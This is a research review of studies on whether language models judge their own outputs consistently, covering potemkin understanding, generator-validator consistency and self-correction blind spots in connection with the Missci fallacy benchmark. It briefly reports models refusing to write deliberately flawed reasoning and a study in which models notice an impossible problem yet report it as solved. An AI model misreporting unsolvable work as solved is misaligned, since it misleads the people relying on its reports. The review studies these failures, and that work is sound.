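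## The same test with other concepts and newer models

Researchers have run similar write-then-judge tests on arithmetic, poetry, game theory, psychology and medicine, with models as recent as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Many of these models are more consistent than GPT-4 was on Missci, but their task was easier, since most of the tests use a yes/no question about a single concept. Scores are lowest on a test where a model has to recognise that its own reasoning leaves something out.

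### Two studies from 2023

In September 2023 ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how often models contradict themselves in this way. They used a generator query to get an answer or a text from a model, and a validator query to have the same model check it. Generator-validator consistency is the share of cases in which the two responses agree.

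Li and colleagues designed their six tasks so that a model could not score well by always giving the same verdict. In three tasks, the model wrote both good and bad answers, so the verdict that counted as consistent varied. In the other three, it chose between two options in random order.

GPT-4 was consistent in 75.8% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Corrected for chance, its score was 0.52, close to the estimated 0.56 for its premises on Missci. Consistency varied widely between tasks. It was 95.3% on trivia questions and 94.3% on rewriting a text in a given style, but only 62.0% on changing one number in an equation to reach a new total, and 52.0% on staying in character when the task conflicted with the character's beliefs.

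Li and colleagues also raised consistency without human labels. They had Alpaca-30B, a small open model, answer both queries, then trained it only on the pairs of answers that agreed. Three rounds of this raised its consistency from 65.1% to 94.1%. Training on all the pairs instead left it at 63.4%.

The quality of the answers mostly improved as well, but it did not always rise with consistency. On the equation task, the share of correct answers rose from 44% to 63% in the first round, then fell to 48% by the third. Consistency on the same task rose from 82% to 97% between the first and third rounds.

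*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general reason to expect mismatches. Language models learn by reproducing expert text, so they may write it better than they understand it, whereas people usually have to understand a kind of text before they can write it well. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than people at writing a response, but worse at picking the right response from a list.

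GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the wrong options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. Missci's nine fallacy classes are more like the subtly wrong options.

In another experiment, West and colleagues had the models write a text and then answer multiple-choice questions about it. The models often answered incorrectly, and people did better on the same questions even though they had not written the texts. West and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that people would answer almost perfectly about texts they had written themselves.

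Cases with more than one right answer are common in Missci, but neither study looked at them specifically. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, also from 2023, tested such cases using number sequences with several correct continuations. OpenAI's models gave consistent answers across contexts in 67% to 82% of cases on average, and the more capable models were more consistent. A sequence that fits two rules is a fair analogy for a premise that fits two fallacy classes, although the rules are much more precise than the classes.

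### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can safely assume a person who defines a haiku correctly can also recognise one, but that we can't assume this of a language model. The paper uses the term "potemkin" for a model's failure to use a concept it seems to understand, after Potemkin villages, which are only façades.

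Their argument starts from how people misunderstand concepts. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the error. Exams work because people misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. A model might misunderstand it in a way no person would and still pass the exam.

Formally, an interpretation f of a concept assigns 1 to every text that it treats as a valid use of the concept and 0 to every other relevant text. The correct interpretation is f\*. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that any *human* interpretation that gets all of S right must be f\*. A model has potemkin understanding if

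f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*.

Each x on which f and f\* differ is a potemkin.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as the keystone and tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Several of these concepts are related to fallacies. The literary techniques include the enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise, which is the form most of Missci's claims take. The biases include the sunk cost fallacy (continuing something because of what one has already invested) and black-and-white thinking, which resembles a False Dilemma.

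The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but they did much worse when they had to use a concept they had just defined correctly. Their error rate was about 40% both when they wrote an example under set constraints and when they edited a text so that it did or did not fit the concept. When they classified examples, they were wrong about 27% of the time, while guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. When a model also had to classify several examples correctly before it was credited with understanding, its later answers were only modestly better.

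These results depend on a comparison with people, but Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks. They show examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would hardly make. However, some of the tasks were hard. In game theory, for instance, a model might have to construct a payoff table with exactly the required number of optimal outcomes, and a person who can define the concept might fail at that too.

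### The incoherence test

A model that misuses a concept may consistently apply one mistaken idea of it or switch between conflicting ideas. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether its own text was an example. Half of the 2,880 texts were meant to be non-examples, so always answering "yes" would do no better than chance.

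The incoherence score is twice the share of mismatches. A score of 0 means the model was always consistent, and guessing would give a score of 1. The overall scores in the study's table range from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, although the paper's text gives the lower end as 0.02. GPT-4o's score corresponds to mismatches on 32% of its texts.

The table below gives the scores for psychological biases, the domain most like fallacies, along with the match rates those scores imply. The last column shows how often the models agreed with psychologists about whether a Reddit post displayed a given bias, counting only biases the model had defined correctly.

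| Model | Incoherence, all concepts | Incoherence, biases | Match rate, biases | Agreement with psychologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.00 | 100% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 100% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.19 | 0.00 | 100% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.02 | 99% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 98% | 65% |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 0.07 | 96% | not tested |
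| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.13 | 0.12 | 94% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.38 | 81% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.44 | 78% | 69% |

Seven of the nine models recognised at least 94% of their own examples and non-examples of biases, but were far less accurate on posts written by people. DeepSeek-R1 never contradicted itself, yet agreed with the psychologists on only 59% of the posts, where guessing would give 50%. On Missci, by contrast, both models did better on the annotators' premises than on the ones they wrote themselves.

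The clarity of the texts probably explains the difference. Missci's annotators wrote their premises to fit a class, while the Reddit posts came from people describing quarrels with their partners. Psychologists may well disagree about such a post, and the study settled each case by a majority of three. A model that writes its own example of the sunk cost fallacy can make the fallacy obvious. In Missci the model had less freedom, because its premise had to fill a gap in a particular argument.

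Claude 3.5's weakness seems to be in judging. When it had to write texts that showed two biases and avoided a third, the psychologists accepted all its scored texts. But when it judged its own texts in the incoherence test, it contradicted itself 22% of the time. In game theory, its incoherence score was 1.04, slightly worse than guessing.

High agreement on short examples doesn't carry over to longer answers. Mancoridis and colleagues also had the models write new questions related to an exam question they had answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. The models also graded versions of these answers into which they had inserted a subtle error. On the same scale from 0 to 1, o3-mini scored 0.66, meaning that about a third of its grades were inconsistent with whether it had inserted an error. Claude 3.5 had the best score, 0.36.

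Mancoridis and colleagues describe these scores as a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. If a model rejects an answer it generated as correct, either the answer or the grade is wrong, and both show a misunderstanding. If it accepts a wrong answer it generated as correct, the test misses the error. This argument holds only if every contradiction reflects a misunderstanding. Some will be random variation between runs, and others may come from the strict grading prompt, which told the model to accept an answer only if all its reasoning was correct.

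### Twelve tests on newer models

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek Chat, and Mistral Large. The questions came from five benchmarks on general knowledge and reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work. For each question, the model first named the concept behind it in up to three words, such as "Bayes' rule". It then wrote something that relied on the concept and judged the result. This produced 3,951 pairs of answers, about 33 for each model and test, covering 491 concepts.

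Mancoridis and Hitzig left out cases in which the model named no usable concept or got the original multiple-choice question wrong. The scores therefore measure models' consistency on questions they can mostly answer. All scores below are corrected for chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Two of the twelve tests have the model rewrite a multiple-choice question and then solve it. In one, the model must change the question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 on this and GPT-5.1 scored 0.20, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71. A low score does not show where the error occurred, because the model may have rewritten the question badly and then solved it correctly.

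Six tests similar to the incoherence test use examples and lists. Models usually confirmed that their examples were valid (0.89 on average) and that a list with a deliberate error contained one (0.91). They less often confirmed that a deliberately invalid example was invalid (0.67). Mistral Large scored −0.44 on that test, meaning it classified its invalid examples as invalid only 28% of the time.

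Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected its own lists unusually often. It found the error in every list that was supposed to contain one, but it accepted only 39% of the lists of attributes that were supposed to be true and 26% of the lists of valid examples. Some of these rejections may be right, since one wrong item makes a whole list wrong and longer lists have more chances for a mistake. A pipeline that discards whatever the model rejects would lose most of these lists.

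### Judging its own flawed reasoning

The remaining four tests are the closest recent evidence on flawed argument steps. The model answers a question and gives a short explanation that is correct, wrong or incomplete, depending on the instructions. It must present even a flawed explanation as sound. The model then sees the question and answer in a new prompt, which attributes the answer only to a "model", and is asked whether the answer has the property the instructions called for.

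| What the model writes | What it should then confirm | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, correct reasoning | Both are correct | 0.66 |
| Correct answer, wrong reasoning | The answer is correct but the reasoning is incorrect or misleading | 0.58 |
| Wrong answer, wrong reasoning | Both are wrong | 0.79 |
| Correct answer, incomplete reasoning | The answer is correct but the reasoning lacks a key step | −0.08 |

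The instructions for wrong reasoning include a sample answer that gives the correct sum of 2 + 2 but explains that the two numbers make five. The flaws the models wrote were presumably less obvious, since the questions were harder. The next table shows how the models judged their deliberately wrong explanations, with the raw match rate in brackets.

| Model | Correct answer, wrong reasoning | Wrong answer, wrong reasoning |
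|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 (100%) | 0.89 (95%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.90 (95%) | 0.95 (98%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 (93%) | 1.00 (100%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.66 (83%) | 0.80 (90%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.65 (82%) | 0.67 (83%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.56 (78%) | 0.91 (96%) |
| Mistral Large | 0.47 (73%) | 0.57 (79%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.33 (67%) | 0.47 (74%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.24 (62%) | 0.74 (87%) |
| GPT-5 | −0.05 (47%) | 0.59 (79%) |

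Each figure appears to come from about 20 to 50 pairs of answers, judging by the standard errors, so small differences between models mean little. Larger differences are hard to attribute to chance, such as the one between GPT-5, which confirmed its own deliberate flaw in only 47% of cases, and GPT-4o, which was released more than a year earlier and did so in every case.

GPT-4o's higher score does not show that it judges arguments better. "Yes" is always the consistent answer in these tests, so the score may only reflect a habit of agreeing. GPT-5 may also have written explanations that were not wrong, in which case "no" was the correct answer. Mancoridis and Hitzig had a sample of outputs checked for following the format, but nobody checked whether the explanations contained the flaw.

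Nine of the ten models did better when both the answer and the reasoning were wrong. A model that can produce the right answer can detect a wrong one without following the explanation, and may then rate the explanation lower. When the answer is right, the only evidence of a flaw is in the reasoning itself. Systems that check their own work could therefore miss a bad argument that reaches a right answer. Missci's claims are all false, so the task is easier for a model that can already identify them as false.

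### Reasoning that leaves something out

Of the four tests, the one on incomplete reasoning is the most like Missci, where every argument has a gap. It is also the only one on which the models did worse than chance on average. They agreed that their explanation was incomplete in 46% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 23%. A general habit of answering "yes" cannot explain that result.

The test's definition of incomplete reasoning does not fit its own example. This complicates the simplest reading of the result, which is that models fail to notice gaps they have created themselves. The instructions define reasoning as incomplete if an expert could not be sure of the answer from it. The sample answer in the prompt picks 11 as the prime number among 9, 10, 11 and 12 because it is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. Mancoridis and Hitzig consider this incomplete because it does not rule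 out other divisors, such as 5.

In fact the explanation is complete. A number that is not prime has a prime divisor no larger than its square root, and the square root of 11 is about 3.3, so 2 and 3 are the only divisors to check. The other three options are divisible by 2 or 3. A model that imitated this sample would write brief but sufficient explanations, and it would be right to call them complete afterwards.

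An example in the appendix raises the same doubt. GPT-5 had to name the cause of a 13-year-old girl's knee pain and give an incomplete justification. It named a disorder of bone and cartilage and cited her age, her sports injury, the location of the tenderness and several other findings, but left out the X-ray result, which would have helped. GPT-5 then judged the explanation complete. This counts as a mismatch, though a physician might agree with GPT-5's judgement.

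This test was also one of the least repeatable. When Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 17 of its cases five times each, an average of 85.9% of runs gave the most common result, compared with 100% for correct answers with correct reasoning. The low score therefore has at least three causes: gaps the models overlooked, gaps they never created, and an unclear boundary between a short explanation and an incomplete one. Missci has a similar boundary problem with the Fallacy of Exclusion, since some relevant evidence is always missing.

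### The consistency dilemma

A consistent model seems preferable when a system relies on the model to check its own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested this preference on medical advice, using 215 mistakes that language models had made in simulated conversations with patients and that physicians had confirmed as errors. In one, a patient with heart disease reports chest tightness, and the model treats it mainly as anxiety instead of immediately giving urgent safety instructions. The data record which models repeat each mistake.

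For each model m and medical concept c, the analysis relates three quantities: the share Y of known mistakes that the model repeats, its accuracy A on medical exam questions, and its self-consistency C, averaged over the twelve tests. The statistical model is

E[Y] = logit⁻¹(β₀ + β₁A + β₂C),

where logit⁻¹ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. If consistent models were safer, β₂ would be negative. The estimate was 1.116, so higher consistency went with *more* repeated mistakes. Taken at face value, moving from chance-level to perfect consistency would roughly triple the odds of repeating a mistake. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma.

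The 440 data points come from only nine models, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with 440 independent ones. Gemini 3 Pro is missing because the company's interface for it closed before the medical analysis was finished. With standard errors that allow for the grouping by model, the p-value is 0.036, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. A good part of the finding depends on the test with incomplete reasoning, whose sample answer is wrong. Leaving that test out reduces the coefficient to 0.617, with a p-value of 0.236.

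The link also holds only between models. When each model has its own baseline, so that concepts are compared within a model, the coefficient drops to 0.147 (p = 0.66). So if GPT-5 applies "seizure" more consistently than "asthma", that does not predict which concept it will get wrong more often. The result may help someone choose between models, but it does not show which of a model's judgements to distrust.

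Mancoridis and Hitzig emphasise that the study is observational and covers a selected set of mistakes. Their scores do not rule out a habit of agreeing, which might account for the dilemma by itself, since a model that readily says "yes" might also agree too easily with a patient who blames chest tightness on stress. Differences in medical skill might also explain it. The exam scores were meant to control for skill, but they averaged 90%, leaving little room to distinguish good models from very good ones.

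A model's confirmed answers can still be better than its rejected ones, even if the models that confirm most of their answers are not the safest. On trivia questions, Li and colleagues found that answers the model later confirmed were right about 10 percentage points more often than answers it later rejected.

### Whether stronger models will agree with themselves more

Models that write better responses also tend to be better judges. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) ranked 15 models by the quality of their responses to users' requests, and again by how well they judged other models' responses, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard both times. The correlation between the two rankings (1 means identical) was 0.84 for one set of requests and 0.97 for a harder one. It dropped considerably when they included the cases, more than half of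 the total, in which GPT-4o changed its verdict after the two responses being compared swapped places.

As Liu and colleagues point out, this is a different property from a model's agreement with itself. The two rankings could be identical even if every model judged premises by a slightly different standard from the one it used to write them. The results give reason to expect that a model that writes better premises than GPT-4 will also classify premises better, but they don't show whether its two labels for the same premise will match.

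Newer models are much better at detecting flaws in problems that other people wrote. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) describes tests on pairs of engineering problems, one solvable and one made impossible by an inconsistency. Among pairs whose solvable version the model got right, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected the impossible version in 1 of 16, and its successor, Sonnet 5.5, in 26 of 28. The researchers had used Sonnet 5 to screen the problems, which may exaggerate its weakness. However, Claude Opus 5 also did far better than Opus 4.8, which rejected 5 of 25.

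With a change this large between successive versions, the scores of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 may be a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Opus 4.8 solved 25 of the sound problems but accepted most of their flawed counterparts, which also shows that solving a problem and recognising a flawed one are separate skills. In these tests, though, the flaw came from the question rather than from the model.

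### From yes/no questions to nine fallacy classes

A model can have a high match rate on yes/no questions and a much lower one when it must choose among Missci's nine classes. Suppose a model labels some premises False Equivalence and later answers "yes" 95% of the time when asked whether they are False Equivalences. Suppose also that Ambiguity fits 30% of these premises equally well, and that the model picks one of the two at random when it has to choose. Its match rate is 95% on the yes/no question but 0.95 × (0.70 + 0.15), or about 81%, with nine classes, even though its grasp of the concepts is the same in both cases.

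Another difference from Missci is that the tests of flawed reasoning don't require the model to identify the kind of flaw in the explanation. A model could correctly confirm that its reasoning was wrong and still be unable to tell a Hasty Generalization from a Biased Sample Fallacy. But these tests allow the model to answer that there is no flaw, which Missci's classification prompt does not. This brings them closer to what a model has to do when it reviews its own work, although asking about a flaw already hints that there may be one.

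Newer models may also decline to write the flawed step. About 8% of the attempts in the reasoning tests ended in a refusal, and Mancoridis and Hitzig excluded them. GPT-5.2, for example, would not give a deliberately wrong explanation of how often a 56-year-old should exercise. The Missci task requires a more sensitive kind of error, a false premise that makes a health claim look well supported. If a model refused mainly on the more dangerous claims, its match rate would cover only the harmless ones, so a repeat of the test would have to report refusals too.

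## What a mismatch shows about the model's knowledge

When a model gives its own premise two different labels, the mismatch may not show that it lacks a single, stable concept of the fallacy. That conclusion depends on the assumption that a model with such a concept would give the same sentence the same label both times.

The argument assumes that only one class fits the sentence, that the model judged the sentence properly when it first named the class, that both prompts ask for the same thing, that both give the same information, and that the model's answers do not vary at random. Each of these five assumptions could be false, which gives five rival explanations for a mismatch. In the table, the generation label is the class the model named in the generation call, and the classification label is the class it named in the classification call.

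| Explanation | Mismatches to expect | Experiment to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels fit | Switches between classes that often share a gap | Ask a separate yes/no question about each class, and about one that does not fit |
| The generation label was wrong | Switches from a worse label to a better one | Have people judge both labels without knowing which call produced them |
| The prompts make different demands | The same switch each time, until the task wording changes | Keep the sentence and the information fixed, and change only the task |
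| The second call lacks context | Switches where the flaw shows only against the study, as with Exclusion | Run the classification call with and without the publication context |
| Random variation | As many switches between two runs of one call as between the two calls | Repeat both calls on the same sentence |
| No stable concept | Switches that remain after all these checks, even on clear sentences | Combine the checks, then examine the model's internals |

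Suppose GPT-4 writes this premise for the vaccine claim: "The spike protein is just as harmful when it comes from a vaccine as when it comes from the virus." It labels the sentence Ambiguity when writing it, then labels it False Equivalence in the classification call. Any of the six explanations could account for this mismatch.

### Both labels fit

The sentence uses one phrase for two slightly different proteins, which is a reason to call it Ambiguity. It also claims the two are equally harmful, which makes it False Equivalence. If GPT-4 accepts both readings, it should answer "yes" when asked about either class and "no" when asked about Hasty Generalization.

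A rough calculation suggests that gaps fitting more than one fallacy class explain only part of GPT-4's mismatches. At most a quarter of the gaps in Missci have more than one accepted class. If GPT-4 chose at random between two fitting labels in each call, half of those gaps would produce a mismatch. That would be at most about 12.5% of all gaps, while the observed mismatch was 39%. Gaps with several fitting classes could explain more of the mismatches than this, because the annotators did not list every possible fallacy and GPT-4's sentences were less clear than theirs.

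*Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023) tested models on number sequences for which the researchers knew the correct answers. The sequence 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 if the rule is 4x + 3, but with another 15 if the rule combines the binary digits of 3x and 3. Models continued such sequences in one prompt and stated the rule in another. The two answers were consistent if the stated rule produced the whole sequence, including the continuation. GPT-4's answers were consistent in 82% of cases, compared with about 15% expected from choosing at random among valid answers at its level of accuracy. A model can therefore give consistent answers in two separate prompts even when several answers are correct.

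A model that gives one answer may still give weight to others. The researchers could see the probabilities of possible next words for only one of the models, text-davinci-003. In most cases, this model assigned a higher probability to a correct continuation it had not chosen than to any wrong one. This was much rarer for rules, at 30% of cases or fewer. The study's main tests always used the most probable answer, which hides these alternatives. The researchers warn that consistent answers do not prove internal consistency.

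### The generation label was wrong

On a stricter reading, the example premise is not ambiguous because it names both sources of the protein, so only False Equivalence fits and the classification call corrected a mistake. This is plausible for GPT-4, since human judges often found that its label did not fit the premise it had just written. The mismatch would then show that the model can recognise the fallacy but failed to do so when it first labelled the premise.

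*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates a lack of knowledge from a failure to use it. The benchmark presents the same error either as part of the user's message or as something the model has already written. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the error is "The answer is 3". One model corrected this error when it came from the user but not when it appeared in the model's own answer.

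If P(own) is the share of cases in which a model still reaches the right answer after an error in its own text, and P(user) is the share after the same error in the user's message, the blind spot is

1 − P(own) / P(user).

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. Fourteen open models without special training in reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models could often have found the right answer. Reasoning models, which write out and revise their thinking before answering, had a small blind spot or did better on their own errors than on the user's.

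Tsui inserted most of these errors, so the 64.5% figure does not estimate how often models miss their own mistakes. A separate check used errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors came from the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. In those cases, the models had the relevant knowledge but had not used it on their own text. The remaining errors could reflect either missing or unused knowledge, since a model may also fail to use what it knows when checking a user's text.

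Missci's classification call puts the model's sentence in the prompt, as in the condition where models did better. It also removes the original label, so the model has no earlier answer to stay consistent with. To test whether an earlier answer affects the classification, researchers could place the spike-protein sentence and the label "Ambiguity" either in the model's own unfinished answer or in the user's message. If the model corrected only the user's version, it probably had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it when it produced the original mismatch. Current reasoning models may produce fewer such mismatches because they can revise the label before they answer.

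### Different demands and missing context

Even a model with a stable concept of a fallacy could give different labels under the two prompts, because they give it different roles. As the writer, GPT-4 may name the device it used, one phrase for two proteins, while as the critic it may name the most obvious fault, the unsupported comparison.

Even a small change in the question can produce contradictory answers. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, asked six models which of several possible answers to a question were correct and, in a separate prompt, which were incorrect. One question was to find the largest whole number n for which 101 × n² is at most 10,000, with the options 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. GPT-4 correctly chose 9, but then listed 9, 10 and 11 as incorrect.

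If D is the set of answers that a model calls correct, R the set it calls incorrect and A the set of all options, the inconsistency score for a question is

1 − F1(D, A \ R),

where A \ R contains the options that the model did not call incorrect. The F1 score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Averaged over three datasets and expressed in percent, the inconsistency was about 40 for GPT-4 and 80 for the small Llama 3.

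These scores overstate how often the models contradict themselves. If GPT-4 had listed only 10 and 11 as incorrect, it would have said nothing false but still scored 50 on that question for leaving out 7 and 8. Two empty answers score 100, and some of the open models often gave no usable answer.

However, a model that misreads the task can look as if it holds two views of the same answer. The six models' scores rose with their error rates on a separate test of negation (a correlation of 0.67). GPT-4's inconsistency on one of the maths datasets fell when the prompt explained what "incorrect options" meant or included the reasoning behind each option.

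Models' answers to fallacy questions also depend on the question's format. In *Reason from Fallacy* (2024), the order of the answer options easily changed the answers of every model except GPT-4. When asked about fallacies, some of the models also tended to find them in sound sentences.

A lack of context in the second call could have a similar effect. The publication context in the generation call states that the experiments used viral protein. From this, GPT-4 can infer that "the spike protein" means one thing in the study and another in the claim, which favours Ambiguity. Without that context, the comparison in the sentence stands out more, which favours False Equivalence. The effect is probably small here because the sentence names both sources, but it should be larger for a Fallacy of Exclusion. This explanation is the easiest to test because only one line of the prompt has to change.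 The test would also show how much it matters that Glockner and colleagues describe the second prompt in two different ways.

### Random variation

The premise might also get different labels because GPT-4 does not classify it consistently from run to run. Comparing the disagreement between the two calls with the disagreement across repeated runs of each call would test this.

For a single premise, let aₖ be the probability that the model names class k directly after writing the sentence, and bₖ the probability that it names class k in the classification call. The two labels match with probability

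M = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₉b₉.

Two runs of the same call agree with probability A = a₁² + … + a₉² for the generation label and B = b₁² + … + b₉² for the classification label. It follows that

(A + B)/2 − M = ½ [(a₁ − b₁)² + … + (a₉ − b₉)²].

The right-hand side is zero if the model has the same label probabilities in both calls, and positive otherwise. Suppose GPT-4 names Ambiguity in 60% of runs and False Equivalence in 40% when it has just written the sentence, but 20% and 80% when it classifies the sentence. Then A is 0.52, B is 0.68 and M is 0.44. The labels differ in 56% of cases. Run-to-run variation accounts for 40 percentage points of this, and the difference in label probabilities between the calls accounts for the other 16.

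To measure A, researchers have to keep the sentence fixed and repeat only the labelling. They can do this by starting the model's answer with the sentence and letting the model continue from there. Open models allow this, but Tsui notes that most closed ones do not.

Only results for individual questions can show whether a model contradicts itself on the same questions each time it is tested. Ahn and Yin regard prompt-reverse inconsistency as systematic because the scores barely changed over five runs. For example, GPT-4's score on the 5,000 questions of one dataset varied by only about 0.3 points. But an average over that many questions would be stable even if the model contradicted itself on a different set of questions in each run.

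### Stated judgements and internal probabilities

For open models, researchers can read off the probability of each class name instead of estimating it from repeated runs. They can also use probabilities to check whether a model's statements about language match how it uses language.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing a model's knowledge on simple language tasks. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Researchers can measure the two probabilities directly, or they can ask the model which word is more likely to come next. In six models from the GPT-3 and Flan-T5 families, direct measurement was nearly always at least as accurate as asking. The two methods generally agreed less when the question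 was less like plain word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) extended the comparison to 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. It tested whether each model could tell a grammatical sentence from a nearly identical ungrammatical one, both by measuring the probabilities the model assigned and by asking it. Both methods usually gave the right answer, but they agreed only weakly (a kappa of about 0.25), so they tended to fail on different sentences. The smaller models did better when measured by probability, and those with at least 70 billion parameters did better when asked.

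Song and colleagues also tested whether models have special access to their own probabilities. If so, a model's stated judgements should predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a near-copy, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. The study found no such advantage. A model's stated judgement of a sentence therefore need not reflect whatever guides its writing.

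The comparison with Missci is imperfect, because both of its labels are stated judgements. The grammar results suggest a possible split between how a model writes fallacies and how it labels them, but they do not explain why two stated labels would differ. A direct measure of the writing side is possible, however. Let s be the spike-protein sentence. A researcher could ask the model to write a False Equivalence for the gap, measure the probability that it would write exactly s, then do the same for Ambiguity and calculate

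log P(s | False Equivalence) − log P(s | Ambiguity).

A positive result would mean the sentence is more typical of what the model writes as a False Equivalence. If the result were clearly positive but the generation label was Ambiguity, the model's label would not match how it usually writes.

### What the model's internals could add

Behavioural tests can show whether mismatches exceed random variation and whether the wording or the context causes them, but not whether the same internal process produces both labels, because different processes can give the same answers.

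Apparently no one has published a test of whether language models represent fallacy classes internally. The nearest work is an analysis by Shen and colleagues of two cases in which a fallacious argument had led Llama 3.1 8B to a wrong answer. They translated the model's internal state at each layer into the word it would most likely produce at that point. Up to layer 19, these words were unrelated to the answer. In layers 20 to 25, they were words such as "None" and "neither". Shen and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between what the model had learned and the argument's claim. Two cases are little evidence for that interpretation, and the analysis does not address whether the model distinguishes one fallacy from another.

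Researchers could test this by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the annotators' class for gold premises from the model's internal state. They would then apply it to the model's own premises in both calls. If the probe found False Equivalence in the spike-protein sentence both times but the model's label changed, the model would seem to represent the fallacy consistently and go wrong only when naming it. If the probe's result changed too, the case for a stable concept would be weaker.

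A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. To test whether the information affects the answer, researchers have to change the model's internal state. To do this for the blind spot, Tsui calculated the average difference between a model's internal states when an error was in its own text and when the same error was in the user's message. Shifting the state towards the "user" side made Llama 3.1 8B correct more of its own errors, while shifting it in a random direction generally made little difference. Qwen 2.5 7B responded similarly on two of the three datasets and had little room to improve on the third. The same method could show whether a "False Equivalence" pattern influences both labels or only one.

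### Whether a match shows knowledge

Neither a match nor a mismatch proves whether a model has a concept, since a model may match by repeating the same mistake. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for such errors in models' answers to science and trivia questions. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing.

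Among Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples. The number of self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they make up a growing share of mistakes as models get larger. If the same holds for fallacy labels, match rates will rise with model size, even where a model keeps misapplying a label.

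Self-consistent errors are also hard to detect. Tan and colleagues measured how reliably detection methods rated wrong answers as more suspicious than right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a method based on disagreement between samples scored 0.88 on varying errors but 0.46 on self-consistent ones, because the samples for self-consistent errors agree by definition. The score of a probe of the model's internal state also fell, from 0.92 to 0.79. Access to the internals may therefore help least with the errors that a match rate doesn't reveal.

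A second model can help. Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B did so. Adding a probe of a second model's internal state while it read the answers raised the score for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.79 to 0.87. This suggests also having a different model classify each premise in Missci.

A match across Missci's two prompts is somewhat stronger evidence of a stable concept than 16 identical answers to one prompt, because the model has to give the same label in two different tasks. A model that consistently misunderstood the fallacy would also give matching labels. Glockner and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 confused biased samples with Hasty Generalization because people in online discussions use that term loosely for any faulty generalisation. A model that used the term this way would have a stable concept, but a broader one than the annotators'.

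Even a correct label can come from bad reasoning. Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, checked models' explanations on short questions about whom a pronoun refers to. On one set of 50 questions, 28% of GPT-3.5's explanations and 10% of Claude 3 Opus's either contradicted themselves or paired sound reasoning with a wrong answer or flawed reasoning with a right one. In one example, a model picked the right person because "his" refers to a man, although that did not rule out the other person in the sentence. The explanation in Missci's classification call is therefore worth reading, but it may not show why the model chose the label.

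### Whether to call it knowledge

The best argument for using the word "knowledge" is that we normally credit people with a concept if they apply it well in most clear cases. GPT-4 chose the same class as the annotators, out of nine, for about three quarters of the gold premises. Tsui's results show that a model can have the right answer available and not use it. A person who first calls the spike-protein premise ambiguous and then, on reflection, calls it a false equivalence still has both concepts, and trained annotators also disagree about such cases.

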